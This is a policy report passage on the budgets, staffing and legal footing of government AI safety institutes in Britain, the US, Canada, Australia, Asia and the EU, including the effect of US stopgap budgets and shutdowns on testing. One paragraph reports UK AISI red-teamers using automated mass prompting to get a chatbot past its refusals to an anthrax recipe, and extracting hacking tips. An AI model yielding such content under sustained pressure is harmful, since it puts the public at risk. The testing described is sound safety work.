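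The increase followed months of AI security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in several during testing, and on 22 October governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, AFP reported. The government announced its AI package two days later. Budget decisions take weeks, so the PHP flaws came too late to explain the package, but the earlier incidents probably contributed to it. The trade association techUK had also asked for more funding for the institute in its Budget submission, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

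UK AISI got less than a third of the new money for AI security, which techUK put at more than £415 million. The government also promised £165 million for biosecurity, including a new laboratory, and £70 million for a center that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Both subjects overlap with the institute's work. The new bodies could become useful partners, but they will also compete with it for specialists and for money in the next Spending Review.

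### What a multi-year settlement protects

The settlement mainly helps the institute to plan. It can offer a researcher a three-year contract, or reserve computing time beyond the end of the financial year, knowing roughly what it will be able to pay. The director of the US center doesn't have that assurance. The institute also doesn't have to justify its existence to politicians every year.

However, the government can reopen a settlement before it ends, and did so twice in 2026 to pay for defense. Reeves moved capital funding from other departments, including money for roads and energy, into a £15 billion defense plan, UK Defence Journal reported. This left £4.7 billion to find. In his October Budget, Healey raised about £3 billion of it by asking departments to cut their capital budgets by 1% each between 2027/28 and 2029/30, according to LBC's *Healey warns of more 'hard decisions' and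 departmental spending cuts*.

R&D counts as capital, so these cuts can affect the institute. If DSIT spread them evenly, the institute would lose £600,000 a year from its original £60 million, far less than it gained from the same Budget. But departments can choose where to cut. One percent of DSIT's capital budget for 2026/27 was £152 million, more than twice the institute's budget for that year, so DSIT could cut a small body's funding heavily to find savings of that size.

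The next Spending Review is due in 2027, and Healey has indicated that it will bring further departmental cuts. The Treasury can use it to replace the 2025 plan's figures for later years. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, a few months into the last year of that plan. A new government can hold its own review and is not bound by its predecessor's promises. In August 2024, a month after taking office, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, arguing that the Conservatives had never set aside the money.

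The institute's move to the Cabinet Office adds another uncertainty, because DSIT drew up its budget plan. Normally a team's money moves with it. When the government transferred cybersecurity teams from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, it moved their budget in the Supplementary Estimate the following February. On the same timetable, UK AISI's money would move in early 2027. The Cabinet Office has no research budget comparable to DSIT's £14 billion, so it may find it harder to provide another £3 million during the year. But a body at the center of government has better access to the prime minister, which could help the institute in the 2027 review.

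### Six times or eight times the American budget?

The Associated Press estimated the ratio at eight to one, and Transformer estimated it at nearly six to one. The estimates differ mainly because only Transformer counted the US center's $10 million loan. The ratio also depends on the choice of year and exchange rate.

The table uses an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound throughout. This rate comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (October 2026), which converted £120 million to $161 million.

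| UK AISI's budget | In dollars | The US center's budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (2026/27) | $80.5 million | $10 million (fiscal 2026 ceiling) | 8.0 |
| £66 million (2025/26, original) | $88.6 million | $10 million (fiscal 2026 ceiling) | 8.9 |
| £69 million (2025/26, final) | $92.6 million | $10 million (fiscal 2026 ceiling) | 9.3 |
| £66 million (2025/26, original) | $88.6 million | $15 million (ceiling plus half the loan) | 5.9 |
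| £60 million (2026/27) | $80.5 million | $27 million (fiscal 2027 request) | 3.0 |

The Associated Press's ratio matches a comparison of £60 million with the $10 million that Congress suggested for the center. It could also come from £66 million at an older exchange rate, since £66 million would be 8.3 times the center's $10 million at $1.25 to the pound, roughly the rate in early 2025.

If the British budget of £66 million is nearly six times the American total, that total is about $15 million. Spreading the $10 million loan over two years and adding it to an annual allocation of $10 million gives this figure and a ratio of 5.9. Counting the whole loan in one year would raise the total to $20 million and reduce the ratio to between four and four and a half. This is a reconstruction from the published numbers, and other combinations could produce a similar result.

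The eight-to-one ratio is the better estimate of the gap in regular funding for 2026, because it leaves out the loan. But a dollar comparison doesn't measure how much testing each institute can do. Salaries differ between the two countries, UK AISI spends part of its budget on grants to outside researchers, and the US center can draw on specialists whom other agencies pay.

The gap may soon narrow or widen. If Congress gave the center the $27 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027, the British budget would be three times as large at £60 million, or five times as large at £100 million. If the American allocation stayed at $10 million and the British budget rose to £100 million, the British budget would be more than 13 times as large.

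## How other governments fund comparable bodies

The US center's regular allocation of $10 million is much smaller than the British budget but larger than what Canada and Australia spend. Canada gives its testing institute an average of about US$7 million a year and Australia about US$5 million, at 2025 exchange rates. Per inhabitant, however, both countries spend around six times as much as the US. Unlike these bodies, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator, with more than 140 staff and the power to demand access to a model.

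The table gives the latest official budget for each body. A dash means that no separate figure is readily available, though the government may publish one.

| Body | Host | Budget and period | Staff | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Industry ministry | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | — | Government decision |
| Australia | Industry ministry | A$29.8 million over four years from 2025/26, then A$7.9 million a year | — | Government decision |
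| Singapore | University research center | S$50 million from October 2022, for the whole center | — | Designation by a government agency |
| Japan | Technology agency | — | About 30 (December 2025) | Government decision |
| South Korea | Public research institute | — | 8 (November 2024), about 30 planned | AI Basic Act, Article 12 |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | — | Over 140 (2026) | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act |
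| France | Network of existing agencies | — | — | Government decision |
| India | Network of research partners | — | — | Government decision |

### Canada's five-year sum

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The Canadian institute and the US center are separate bodies that share the abbreviation CAISI.

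Only part of the money pays for work inside government. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, explains that an office in the ministry handles policy and foreign partnerships while two other organizations run the research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funds projects that scientists propose. The National Research Council, the government's main research organization, runs projects the government chooses and had started 13 by late 2025.

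The subjects include autonomous AI agents and methods for evaluating models, but also extend beyond dangerous capabilities to deepfake detection, fake evidence in the courts and bias against speakers of minority dialects. The institute also signed a C$1 million partnership with UK AISI to fund research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

In June 2026, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promised C$50 million "to expand the capabilities" of the institute. This would double the institute's budget if the money were new, but the government did not say whether it was. *An Industrial Strategy for AI*, by the lobbying and public affairs firm Counsel Public Affairs, traced the sum to the 2024 budget, which would mean that ministers had announced the original C$50 million twice. The firm found that only about C$1 billion of the strategy's C$7.8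 billion was new.

The November 2026 budget somewhat supports this reading. The AI measures listed in BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* include C$6.2 million for Canada's membership of an international AI partnership, but nothing for the institute. However, the list is a summary and could omit a small item.

A month later, on 3 December, AI minister Evan Solomon announced C$2 million for the institute's cybersecurity research, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organizations. The C$2 million equals a fifth of the institute's average annual budget, but it is unclear whether it is in addition to the original C$50 million.

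If the five years began with the 2024/25 financial year, the original money will run out in March 2029. Ministers could then close the institute by leaving it out of the next budget, without having to cut existing funding, and its supporters would have to argue for new money. By 2028, the institute will already struggle to offer researchers two-year contracts.

The planned savings at Canada's industry ministry already include not renewing parts of two innovation programs, according to its *2026-27 Departmental Plan*. The ministry intends to save C$723.8 million in 2026/27 and C$936.5 million in 2028/29, which would be the institute's last funded year. There is no evidence that these savings have affected the institute so far.

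The fixed sum has also given the institute some stability. Justin Trudeau's government provided it, and Mark Carney's government kept it after he became prime minister in March 2025. But both men are Liberals, and no government of another party has yet had to decide what to do with the institute.

### Australia's permanent money and changed task

Australia's institute has funding with no set end date. Officials call this "ongoing" funding, which stays in the government's spending plans until ministers remove it. After the first four years, it continues at A$7.9 million a year, according to a budget document in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Parliament still has to approve the money each year, but the institute's opponents, rather than its supporters, would have to propose a change.

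The institute depends on its host department for administrative support as well as money. An internal setup plan, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law, has the institute using the department's personnel, IT, communications and property teams. The institute had to hire technical staff and obtain computer systems before it could start testing. If a department gave these jobs low priority, it could delay the tests by months without cutting the institute's budget.

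Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, called for the country's AI Safety Institute to receive A$100 million a year, about 13 times its current average, in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026). She noted that this would still be a tiny part of the A$735 billion federal budget. Industry minister Tim Ayres defended the modest start in AAP's *AI on a budget*, saying that more staff were joining and the institute would get stronger over time.

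Australia also provides the best documented case of a government changing the task of such a body. In 2024 it announced an AI advisory body that was expected to help develop mandatory rules. In November 2025 it announced the institute, which replaced that body, AAP reported. The institute monitors risks, helps regulators and advises where laws might need updating. The government initially said the institute would also ensure that companies complied with Australian law, according to Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*. Ayres later clarified that it would advise rather than regulate.

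This change happened without a change of government, since the Labor Party was in power throughout. It was also easier than rewriting the mandate of a working institute, because ministers replaced one plan with another before the institute had opened. There is no documented case outside Britain and the United States of a new government cutting a testing institute's budget. But most of these institutes are less than three years old, and several have no readily available budget that would show a cut.

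### Units inside larger institutions

Japan's institute involves 12 ministries and agencies and five related organizations, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The arrangement resembles the one in South Korea, where the testing institute belongs to a large public laboratory, although Japan's host is a technology and cybersecurity agency rather than a research institute.

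A government can open an institute quickly inside an existing organization, because the host already has a payroll, offices and secure computers. But the institute then has to compete with the host's other work for people and money, and the host can shift both away from it with little publicity, as NIST can.

The Japanese government has been more open about staffing at its AI safety institute than about funding. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reports that in December 2025 the government drafted a plan to double the institute's staff of roughly 30 "immediately". JD Supra's law and policy commentary *Post Election Japan* reports that the prime minister has since indicated a larger target of around 200, comparable to the British institute. Meeting either target would require a budget for the posts and enough specialists willing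 to work there.

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, which lent it eight employees. It planned to have 18 staff by January 2025 and about 30 eventually, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*. The newspaper said that placing the institute there had a drawback, a shortage of people for safety work and international cooperation. Its director, Kim, assured companies that the institute was not a regulator and would help keep safety rules from becoming obstacles for them.

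National law provides for South Korea's institute, unlike Japan's. The AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, called on the science minister to establish, designate or operate an AI safety institute, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The government had opened one a month earlier. South Korea elected a new president in June 2025, and the version of the act that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) published the following January still had an article on the institute.

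The law therefore survived a change of president, but that is little evidence of how well the institute is resourced, because a minister can keep a legally recognized institute open with eight people or with eighty. The option of either establishing an institute or designating one also suggests that the law protects the function more than the organization that performs it.

Singapore's media and technology agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), designated the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024 (Nanyang Technological University, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). IMDA and the National Research Foundation had been funding the center since October 2022 through a S$50 million grant (Digital Trust Centre, *About Us*). The grant covers research on trustworthy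 technology in general, so comparing all of it with the Canadian or Australian budget would overstate what Singapore spends on AI testing.

The grant may also be close to its end. The Edge Markets reported that the original commitment was for five years, which would end in September 2027 if counted from October 2022. The Singapore AI Safety Institute may therefore have both a shared budget and a funding deadline like Canada's. Its main government partner, IMDA, also has an interest in the industry's success. IMDA describes its job on the institute's *About Us* page as fostering growth in the technology and media sectors alongside regulation.

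France and India rely even more on existing institutions. The French institute coordinates several public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and is not a separate legal entity. India's institute is a network of research partners within a wider government AI program. Ministers would find it harder to shut down all of a network's work at once, but each partner can quietly put its own priorities first.

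### A regulator without a guaranteed staff

The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, about six months before the EU's AI Act entered into force, according to the OECD. The act later gave the office legal duties that no testing institute in the table has. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models and order companies to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

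These powers give the office access, but it still needs people who can examine what it obtains. It is part of the Commission's digital policy department and competes with the department's other work for posts. The AI Act requires the office to supervise developers, but the number of staff it can afford for this depends on the EU budget, which the European Parliament and national governments agree each year. They do so within a seven-year plan, and the current plan ends in 2027.

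Recruitment has been a problem for the EU AI Office from the beginning. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by year-end, but had not found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Meeting that target without losing anyone would have brought it to about 160 people. In 2026 Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model.

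The total also overstates the number of people who supervise developers. The two units that deal with compliance and with the risks of the most advanced models employed 71 people when enforcement began. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring their staff to about 111.

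According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the policy organization Pour Demain considers the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The two units may not match Pour Demain's definition exactly, but on these figures the office would need to add about 50 people after 2027. Until then, it has to choose which companies to examine closely.

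The office's workload may grow faster than its staff. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act that would postpone many duties for high-risk systems but keep the office's powers over general-purpose models. The changes would also have the office oversee many AI systems built on those models or embedded in very large online platforms, according to the Council of the European Union. A version of the proposal became law in July 2026. The Commission needed the European Parliament and the national governments to agree to change the office's legal duties, whereas Australian ministers could replace their planned advisory body by announcing the change.

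## What stopgap budgets and shutdowns do to federal testing work

A missed budget deadline can close the US center for weeks. UK AISI doesn't face this risk, because Parliament approves advance funding for departments before the financial year begins. Congress usually avoids a shutdown by passing a continuing resolution, but that keeps the center at last year's budget while developers keep releasing new models.

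### How a continuing resolution sets the pace of spending

Most continuing resolutions give an agency a rate of spending instead of a fixed sum, according to GAO (2009). Congress usually bases this rate on the previous year's appropriation, and the agency may spend at that rate until the resolution expires. At that rate, a center that received $10 million last year can spend about $830,000 a month.

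The resolution also specifies which activities it covers and for how long. It generally bars activities that Congress did not fund the year before, and it makes exceptions, known as anomalies, for programs that need more money or different rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025) lists these among the six main features of such resolutions.

The current stopgap runs from 1 October to 11 December 2026. Federal Budget IQ reported that it keeps agencies at fiscal 2026 funding levels and prohibits virtually all new programs and contracts unless Congress provided the money and authority for them that year. The Senate added several exceptions, called anomalies, that OMB had proposed, most of them unlikely to be controversial. At $10 million a year, the center's share for these 72 days is about $2 million, compared with $5.3 million at the $27 million a year that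 the administration requested.

The ban on new activities probably harms testing less than the spending rate does. Evaluating a newly released model continues work that the center already does, so a stopgap should not prevent it. A new laboratory or research program might fall under the ban, but the center would struggle to pay for one at last year's rate anyway.

The rate applies to NIST's whole research account, so NIST could let the center spend faster by slowing another laboratory's spending. But managers have reason to be careful, because they don't know how much the final law will provide. If they hire in November expecting an increase that Congress then rejects, they will have to find money for the salaries elsewhere in the spring.

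### An increase that arrives five months late

Suppose Congress gave a testing center $10 million last year and intends to give it $20 million this year, but passes the law five months late. Until then the center may spend only at last year's rate, which comes to about $4.2 million over the five months. That leaves about $15.8 million of the $20 million for the remaining seven months. To use it all, the center would have to increase its spending from about $830,000 a month to about $2.3 million.

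The center needs time to turn new funding into tests. If recruiting an evaluator takes four months, a search that starts on 1 March fills the post in July, with only three months of the fiscal year left. If a computing contract takes three months to negotiate, the machines become available in June. The center could spend faster by buying whatever suppliers can deliver immediately, but that may not be what its evaluators need.

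The center could carry the rest into the next year and hire then, because NIST's research money normally doesn't expire. But it could not go back and test the models that developers released during the winter, and a large unspent balance would make it harder to argue for another increase.

Delays like these may be one reason why NIST obligated only about three-quarters of its AI money in fiscal 2025.

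### No budget on time since the center opened

The US institute dates from 2023, and Congress has not passed a regular appropriation for NIST by 1 October in any year since.

| Fiscal year | Funding on 1 October | Full-year law for NIST | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Stopgap | 9 March 2024 | 160 |
| 2025 | Stopgap | 15 March 2025 | 165 |
| 2026 | None (shutdown until 12 November) | 23 January 2026 | 114 |
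| 2027 | Stopgap | None by early December 2026 | — |

The law for fiscal 2025 was a continuing resolution that kept most accounts at their 2024 level for the entire year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Congress has passed only four full-year resolutions since 2000, and the one for 2025 was the first to replace all 12 regular appropriations bills, according to a Congressional Research Service table. The center therefore spent a second year on the budget that Congress had set when the institute was a few months old.

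Preparing for a shutdown takes up staff time even if Congress averts it. In December 2024, a Commerce Department official told employees that the department was updating its plans for an orderly closure (Pelter, 2024, *Planning for Potential Lapse in Funding*). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had sent staff a similar message before fiscal 2024.

Late federal budgets are normal, so the center's experience isn't evidence of hostility toward AI testing. Congress enacted 186 continuing resolutions between fiscal 1977 and fiscal 2019, or about four a year, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions*. All but three of those 43 years had at least one.

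### What a shutdown stops

During a shutdown, the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to spend or commit money they do not have. It also bars them from accepting voluntary work, except in emergencies involving human life or property, so an unpaid evaluator would not be allowed to finish a test at home. Officials who break the act can face criminal penalties.

The Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2023) describes what happens at NIST during a shutdown. On the first working day, employees report for up to four hours to cancel meetings, secure files and set automatic email replies. Those without an exception then go on furlough, or temporary unpaid leave, and may not use their government laptops or phones. The department cancels most travel and orders many contractors to stop work.

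Work can continue during a shutdown if money other than the current year's appropriation pays for it. It can also continue if a law expressly or implicitly authorizes it, if the president needs it to carry out his constitutional duties, or if delaying it would be reasonably likely to put life or property at significant risk. Employees working under these legal exceptions usually aren't paid until the shutdown ends, while those with another source of funding can be paid as usual. Furloughed employees receive back pay.

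In its 2023 shutdown plan, NIST expected to keep 756 of its 3,381 employees (22%) at work. Of these, 413 would protect life and property, for example by monitoring the agency's research reactor or maintaining its cybersecurity, and another 267 had funding from other sources. The plan predates the US AISI by a few weeks and does not mention AI testing, but it allowed some NIST programs that protect national security to continue.

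During a shutdown, a test of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid might be allowed to continue on national security grounds, or because it protects life and property. Government officials make that judgment, so they could recall evaluators for a model that worried them and leave another model untested, and the public might never learn of either decision. There is no evidence that officials have used a shutdown in this way.

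Unspent money can postpone a closure. The Energy Department's policy is to keep operating on balances from earlier years until they run out (Department of Energy, 2025). *DOE can keep running for up to five days before big changes* (Barber, 2025) reports that the department's plan predicted "no disruption" from a funding lapse of five days or less.

NIST could in principle do the same. The $81 million it carried into fiscal 2026 had no expiry date and equaled about five weeks of spending from its research account at the 2025 rate. Yet the laboratories did not stay fully open, and NIST planned to furlough most of its workforce when the shutdown began. Part of the balance may have been reserved for particular projects.

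Some contract work can continue during a shutdown while the staff who manage it are furloughed. After one funding lapse, NIST said that suppliers had generally kept working if their contracts were already funded and did not require government facilities or active supervision. A computing service that the center had paid for in advance might therefore stay available while the evaluators were barred from using it.

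### What happened at NIST in 2018–19 and 2025

The best record of what NIST loses in a shutdown comes from its neutron research center in Maryland, where scientists use a reactor to study materials. The center doesn't work on AI, but its losses were easy to count because outside researchers book its instruments months ahead.

NIST's reactor was off for holiday maintenance when a 35-day government shutdown began in December 2018, and the agency could not restart it in early January as planned. The center's 29 instruments each lost 25 days of scheduled operation, a combined loss that NIST valued at $3.5 million. More than 100 experiments were canceled, according to *For scientists, the ripple effects of the government shutdown are still spreading* (Rosen, 2019). NIST also estimated that the closure delayed about 35 research articles.

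The disruption continued after NIST reopened. The agency expected complications for at least six months as it rescheduled experiments, and some researchers who had booked spring dates had to make way for others. One team's experiment was delayed because NIST staff had been unavailable to make custom parts and adjust the software. A Danish doctoral student postponed a February trip because she feared a second shutdown, which did not happen.

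The 2025 shutdown lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, over a dispute about health insurance subsidies. *Shutdown plans* (Friedman, 2025) reported that NIST planned to keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees at work, or 34.5%, a larger share than in its 2023 plan. Semiconductor programs probably explain some of the increase, because the CHIPS and Science Act funded them separately and NIST had expected in 2023 to hire up to 255 more people with that money. *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025) reported that about 81% of Commerce Department employees faced furlough.

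No comparable count of lost work at NIST exists for 2025. The neutron center could not have had the same losses again, because it was closed from an accident in 2021 until August 2026, according to Physics Today's *NIST neutron source restarts after prolonged closure*. Other science agencies reported backlogs. *Science Agencies Face Backlogs Following Record-long Shutdown* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the acting head of the National Science Foundation told staff they could not recover the missed time and would have to drop some planned activities. A university team funded by the Air Force could not release its papers because the military laboratory that had to review them was closed. Testing institutes could face the same problem with a finished report that still needs approval.

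The administration also tried to use the shutdown to dismiss people permanently. Zhang (2025) reported in *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* that OMB told agencies to consider layoffs in programs that had no other funding and did not match the president's priorities. At NIST, fewer than 40 people received layoff notices. They worked on manufacturing and business programs that the president had already proposed to eliminate, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Courts blocked layoffs, and the law that reopened the government canceled the notices.

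The administration favored CAISI, and none of these reported layoffs affected it. But the episode shows that a shutdown can give the executive branch an opportunity to act against programs it dislikes.

### What is known about CAISI

The department's 2025 plan mentioned CAISI by name. According to Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025), "certain activities" of the center funded outside the annual appropriations could continue, while most other NIST research stopped. The center had lost many employees earlier that year.

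That sentence in the plan is nearly all the public evidence, and it does not name the activities or the source of their funding. The most likely source is the repayable $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which was separate from NIST's appropriation. Other agencies may also have paid for the work, since the 2023 plan allowed NIST to continue work under interagency agreements. There is no public record of how many CAISI employees stayed at work or which evaluations CAISI postponed.

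Delays may have occurred even though none were reported. A researcher disappointed by a canceled neutron experiment can talk to a newspaper, but a canceled model evaluation is known mainly to the center and the developer, who can release the model without it.

The risk has grown since then, because the June 2026 order gives testers at most 30 days of early access. If a shutdown lasted as long as the one in 2025, it would cover the whole test period of any model submitted in the first two weeks.

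### Why NIST escaped the lapses of early 2026

The law that ended the 2025 shutdown funded veterans' programs, agriculture and Congress, among others, for the full year but kept most agencies on a stopgap until 30 January, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Government Funding*. President Trump signed NIST's full-year appropriation on 23 January, so NIST already had its money when other agencies' funding lapsed at the end of the month.

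That partial shutdown lasted four days. The Department of Homeland Security shut down again from 14 February to 30 April, after Congress failed to agree on limits to immigration officers' tactics, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. At 76 days, it was the longest partial shutdown on record.

A partial shutdown affects the agencies whose funding bills are unfinished, and disputes over immigration or health insurance can decide which agencies those are, as a dispute over a border wall did in 2018–19. NIST's escape therefore had little to do with the importance of its work. Shutdowns are a poor way to punish a testing center for the same reason, but the center can also do little to avoid one.

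### What studies say about the cost of stopgaps

GAO has studied stopgap budgets, known as continuing resolutions, for years, mainly by reviewing the laws and asking officials at selected agencies how they coped. For its 2009 report, it analyzed ten years of stopgap provisions and examined agencies with long experience of stopgaps. In 2018 it testified to Congress, based mostly on its earlier reports, that stopgaps and the threat of shutdowns create uncertainty, complicate operations and lead to inefficiency. By then, GAO had counted stopgaps in all but four of the previous 40 years.

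GAO's *Federal Budget* (2022) examined programs in three departments and found less damage than agencies had feared. Officials described slower hiring and extra paperwork but no major disruption. GAO explained in an accompanying article that some had reduced these effects with funding they could spend over several years.

The Defense Department, the most closely studied case, began 11 of the 12 fiscal years up to 2021 under a continuing resolution, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2021), and has learned to put off service contracts and nonessential training until later in the year. According to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon copes with funding hiccups* (2021), officials warned that bans on new production could raise costs, but GAO found no instance of this in the weapons programs it selected. But the longer a stopgap lasts, the fewer opportunities remain to save money later in the year.

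The administrative burden can still be heavy. In a more recent study, managers of the F-35 fighter jet program told GAO that their financial staff spent an estimated 20% of their time adjusting the budget to stopgap limits. The estimate is the program's own, and a fighter program has a far more complicated budget than a $10 million testing center.

These studies have to rely heavily on officials' accounts because almost every year begins with a stopgap, which leaves GAO few normal years for comparison. Agencies that have adapted to late budgets may no longer notice what they could have done with timely ones.

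The findings are somewhat reassuring about the center's routine work because NIST, like the agencies that coped best, has money that lasts beyond one year and can move funds within a large account. Postponing work until later in the year served the Defense Department well but is much less useful to the center. A training course is still worth taking if it is delayed until July, but if a pre-release test is delayed that long, the public may already have been using the model for months.

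### The 11 December deadline

Congress passed the current stopgap unusually early. The Senate approved it by 90 votes to 6 in August, according to Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026), and the House followed by 370 to 48 on 1 September. President Trump signed it the next day. NPR's *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms* (2026) reported that both parties wanted to avoid a shutdown before the midterm elections and that Senate negotiations on full-year funding had broken down.

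Despite the extra time, none of the 12 regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. If Congress does not act by 11 December, a shutdown could begin the following day.

The main obstacle, again unrelated to AI, is that some Democrats want any new stopgap to restrict funding for the war in Iran. House appropriations chairman Tom Cole wants to finish as many full-year bills as possible. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, prefers to extend all funding into early 2027, when her party will control both chambers. On 20 November Steptoe called a December shutdown "a growing possibility".

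Another stopgap looked more likely by the end of the month. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described one as apparently inevitable and reported that the White House had suggested a measure lasting until 31 March. The anomalies the White House requested included money for missile defense and NASA's moon program, but press accounts of the list do not mention the AI center. On 3 December, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5%, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

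A stopgap until 31 March would keep the center open but limit its spending to last year's rate, or about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year. If Congress then approved the full $27 million request, the center would need to spend the other $22 million in the remaining six months, more than four times as fast. On this timetable, most of the 34 new positions in the request would probably stay vacant for well over half of the year, rather than the quarter that NIST assumed.

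## How budgets and leadership changes affect staff and testing capacity

UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US center. Both can pay a senior researcher about $195,000 a year, a small fraction of what AI companies offer, so each relies on people who will accept a large pay cut for a few years. The US center also has trouble keeping a director.

### What a test uses up

In May 2026 a reporter watched four UK AISI staff try to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The model refused at first, but after the staff used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a recipe, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

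The team needed only six hours because it had already built its tools. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement from September 2026, divides this work between research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, and research engineers, who build systems to run them at scale. A biological test also requires someone who can judge whether a recipe would work, and a secure place to store the answer.

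Computing is the next large cost. UK AISI has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, according to its website. If the institute doesn't pay full price for this access, its budget understates what it can do. The US center has no comparable computing resources of its own. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and an agreement with AI companies to use them, which is one reason some lawmakers have considered moving the center there, Transformer reported.

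Outside researchers add capacity without becoming permanent staff at either institute. UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a test of AI agents that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). UK AISI has also put more than £15 million into research grants. But staff still have to specify outside work and check the results.

### How many people $10 million can employ

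The US center doesn't publish a headcount, and the British figures are approximate. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026. In October the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and was "scaling quickly". Its total headcount is higher because it also employs policy, operations and strategy teams. The comparison with Japan's staffing target suggests a total near 200.

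Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US center. The US center would therefore have fewer than about 33 people if UK AISI has 100, or fewer than about 67 if it has 200.

The center's size can also be estimated from its budget request, which sets aside $5.1 million for 34 new positions. Allowing for vacancies, that would pay for 25.5 years of work at about $200,000 per year. Filling all 34 positions for a full year would cost $6.8 million, or 42% of the $16.1 million increase.

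If the center divided its existing $10 million in the same way, it would have $4.2 million for staff and could employ 21 people. This assumes that the money arrives on time, that NIST doesn't take a further share for overheads, that nobody works for the center on another agency's payroll, and that existing staff cost as much as new ones. The table shows how the number of staff changes with the cost per employee and the share of the budget spent on staff.

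| Share of $10 million spent on staff | At $200,000 each | At $250,000 each | At $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 21 | 17 | 14 |
| 60% | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 27 |

A staff of 20 to 30 is therefore plausible. The 80% row is less plausible because it leaves only $2 million for computing, contractors and everything else. If the center had 21 people and assigned seven each to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, it would have nobody left for management or for testing agents. The 34 new positions would more than double the staff.

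Representative Obernolte has estimated that the center will eventually need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the same cost per employee and division of spending, that would pay for about 210 people, close to the larger estimate of UK AISI's staff.

In Britain, salaries take up a much smaller part of the budget. If UK AISI pays 100 technical staff an average of £110,000, the middle of its advertised scale, each costs about £144,000 including pension contributions and employer's national insurance. The total would be about £14.4 million, less than a quarter of the £60 million planned for 2026/27. Even 200 employees at the same cost would take less than half.

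### Pay limits on both sides of the Atlantic

UK AISI advertises five pay levels for its technical staff:

| Level | Total salary | Of which technical allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £70,395 |

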